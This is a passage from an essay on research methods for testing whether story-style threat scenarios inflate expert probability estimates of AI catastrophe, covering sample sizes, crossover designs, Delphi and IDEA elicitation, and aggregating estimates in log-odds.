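If both groups lower their estimates equally, the story readers are following the argument, and the story has only raised their estimates overall. If the story readers overlook the extra safeguards, their 10% for the strong argument deserves little trust, even if it happens to be right. If they lower their estimates more than the list readers do, that suggests the story made it easier to see what the safeguards do. If neither group responds, the plain list is no better a basis for a forecast than the story, and a b of zero would not have been reassuring.

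### How many people the test needs

Power is the chance that an experiment gives a statistically significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two equal groups needs approximately this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The effect size d is the difference between the group means in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.37, the average effect that Ye and colleagues found for repetition, requires about 115 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.17, their average for news headlines, requires about 540 per group.

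The larger sample is safer because each group here sees only one version. Lesche and Stump cite evidence that the effect of repetition appears reliably only when people see old and new statements together. Only six of the 366 effects that Ye and colleagues pooled came from studies with a 100-point slider, the format closest to a percentage. People who plan experiments also tend to expect larger effects than they find. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average.

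The more people disagree, the smaller b is in standard deviations. If their log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, a b of 0.75 is 0.375 standard deviations, and about 115 people per group are enough to detect it. The 95% interval for b would still run from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so with the list group at 5%, the story group's estimate could be from 6% to 16%. AI experts disagree more. If their log-odds follow a bell curve, the spread of their forecasts of extinction by AI in the 2022 tournament implies a standard deviation of about 3. The same b would then be 0.25 standard deviations, and the experiment would need about 250 experts per group.

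Adjusting for the starting probabilities can reduce the required sample. If they correlate at r with the final answers, the adjustment multiplies the sample by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it from 540 people per group to about 195. The test with the weakened argument needs more people because it compares two differences. Detecting a difference in the story's effect between the strong and weakened arguments takes about four times as many participants in total as detecting a story effect of the same size.

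### Small panels of experts

Few researchers can recruit 500 AI experts. With two groups of ten, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Given how much AI experts disagree, that is roughly the difference between a forecast of 5% and one of 70%.

A crossover design makes better use of a small panel. Each expert judges many threat scenarios, half as lists and half as stories. Each scenario appears as a list for half the panel and as a story for the other half, so differences between experts and between scenarios largely cancel. Suppose that b has a standard deviation of 0.67 between experts, as the repetition effect did in the database, and that the unexplained variation in each answer has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. With 20 experts and 16 scenarios, the panel could detect a b of about 0.55. Unlimited scenarios for the same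 20 experts would lower this only to about 0.44, because the experts would still differ in susceptibility. Forty experts judging eight scenarios each would also reach about 0.44.

Forecasting 16 scenarios would take an expert four hours at the pace used in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). That study allowed cybersecurity experts 15 minutes for each of five questions about AI and malware. Eleven experts accepted the invitation, but only seven answered every question.

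Crossover designs also have a carry-over problem, since reading one version can affect an expert's answers to the next. Someone who has just read about Ingrid may picture her when a later list mentions safeguards, which would raise their answer for the list too and make the measured b too small. Seeing both lists and stories could instead make the contrast obvious and b larger than it would be for someone who reads only one report.

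Each expert should therefore see each scenario only once, and the scenarios should have different plots. A random half of the panel can start with the lists and the other half with the stories. If experts who have already read the stories give higher answers to the lists, carry-over is a likely reason, and the researcher can compare the two halves on their first scenarios alone. Waiting a month between the versions may let images and felt familiarity fade, but it won't remove what an expert has learned, such as the fact that a system could survive on rented machines.

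Randomizing within a working panel is practical. Meijering and Tobi (2018), in *The effects of feeding back experts’ own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, randomly varied whether experts in a real study saw their own earlier ratings along with the group's. A similar experiment on AI risk could vary whether experts see one another's reasons as originally written or as plain lists of claims.

### Delphi, IDEA and combining estimates

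Meijering and Tobi were studying the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on its accuracy in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than the combined answers of people who had no contact with one another; they did worse in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and warned that laboratory versions differ from the original idea of Delphi.

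Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely a risk was to cause each level by 2030. Between rounds, they saw charts of the panel's answers and other experts' comments. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took new measures against them.

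Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that framing may have influenced these answers. They also note that severe harm may be easier to envision for security threats than for gradual social change, which could have affected the ratings. Since every expert read the same description of a given risk, the study can't show how large such effects were. A future panel could give half the experts a concrete case of gradual harm. The risk rated by the fewest experts had only 34 raters, too few for a useful comparison on its own, but a crossover design could combine the comparisons across all 24 risks.

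The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version of Delphi. Experts first study the question alone. For a quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. They then discuss the group's anonymous answers and revise their own in private, without having to agree. A coordinator combines the revised answers by a fixed rule.

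In the Great Barrier Reef study, 44 of the 58 people who stayed for the second round revised at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate. Part of the gain came from clearing up misunderstandings. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would count, on average, in two minutes at a particular reef. One participant changed their answer from 60 to 0.6 during the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. Groups of five to nine people were about as accurate as all 58 combined, so a forecasting project can benefit without a huge panel. Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from simply answering again.

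In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) found that the protocol also performed well on geopolitical forecasts. In the pilot study on malware, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues excluded two experts who turned out to have misinterpreted the question. They also told every expert that criminals had a 25% chance of success without AI. This gave the experts a common starting point but may have anchored their answers. A larger study could vary the figure at random.

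Discussion can spread both vivid stories and good reasons through a group, so the test of presentation should finish before anyone discusses the answers. Afterwards, the coordinator can combine the final estimates without knowing who gave them or which version each person read. Mellers and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's most successful rule averaged forecasts in log-odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters, and then adjusted the result. Averaging forecasts of 1% and 25% in log-odds gives 5.5%, while an ordinary average gives 13%. Researchers tuned the final adjustment on questions with known outcomes, so a panel on AI catastrophe should leave it out.

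The evidence for the separate parts of the proposal is uneven:

| Part of the procedure | Evidence from other subjects | Evidence on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judging claims at first reading | Greatly reduces the effect of repetition on truth ratings for about two days | Apparently untested |
| List or story with matched claims | Stories can change attitudes, but researchers seldom ask for probabilities | Tests of humanlike wording and of single victims only |
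| New or previously seen text | Strong for truth ratings, weak for comparisons between groups | Apparently untested |
| Equally vivid safe story | Imagining different election winners led to different predictions | Apparently untested |
| Asking for the event or its complement | Totals are often near 100%, but not always | Apparently untested |
| Anonymous estimates in two rounds | Usually more accurate on questions with known answers | In use, but nobody can yet score the long-run forecasts |
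| Asking again after a month | The effect of repetition on trivia mostly fades | Apparently untested for stories |

### A short version for one forecaster

Somebody working alone can't be in both the list group and the story group, but can still use parts of the procedure:

1. Before reading a new scenario, write down a probability, the two main reasons for it, and any film or report that the subject brings to mind.
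2. While reading, give each claim a probability before going on to the next.
3. The next day, turn the scenario into a plain list of claims and estimate the total from the list.
4. Write an equally detailed story in which things go well. Then estimate the probability of avoiding the catastrophe without looking at the earlier answers.
5. Convert the answers to log-odds, compare them, and look for a reason for any difference.
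6. Repeat the estimate a month later, before rereading the notes.

If a forecaster estimates 10% after reading the story and 5% from the list, they should check whether the story contained a claim that the list left out. Any such claim belongs on the list. If nothing explains the difference, averaging the two estimates in log-odds gives about 7%, but this is only a compromise, since the true probability may lie outside that range.

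Forecasters can't use these comparisons to measure how susceptible they are to stories in general. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to read each new scenario as a list or a story, and the answers vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. Detecting a personal story effect of 0.75 in log-odds with 80% power would take about 56 scenarios. A colleague can help more quickly by turning a report into a list of claims before the forecaster sees it. The forecaster then makes an estimate from the list, reads the original, and explains in writing any change in the estimate.
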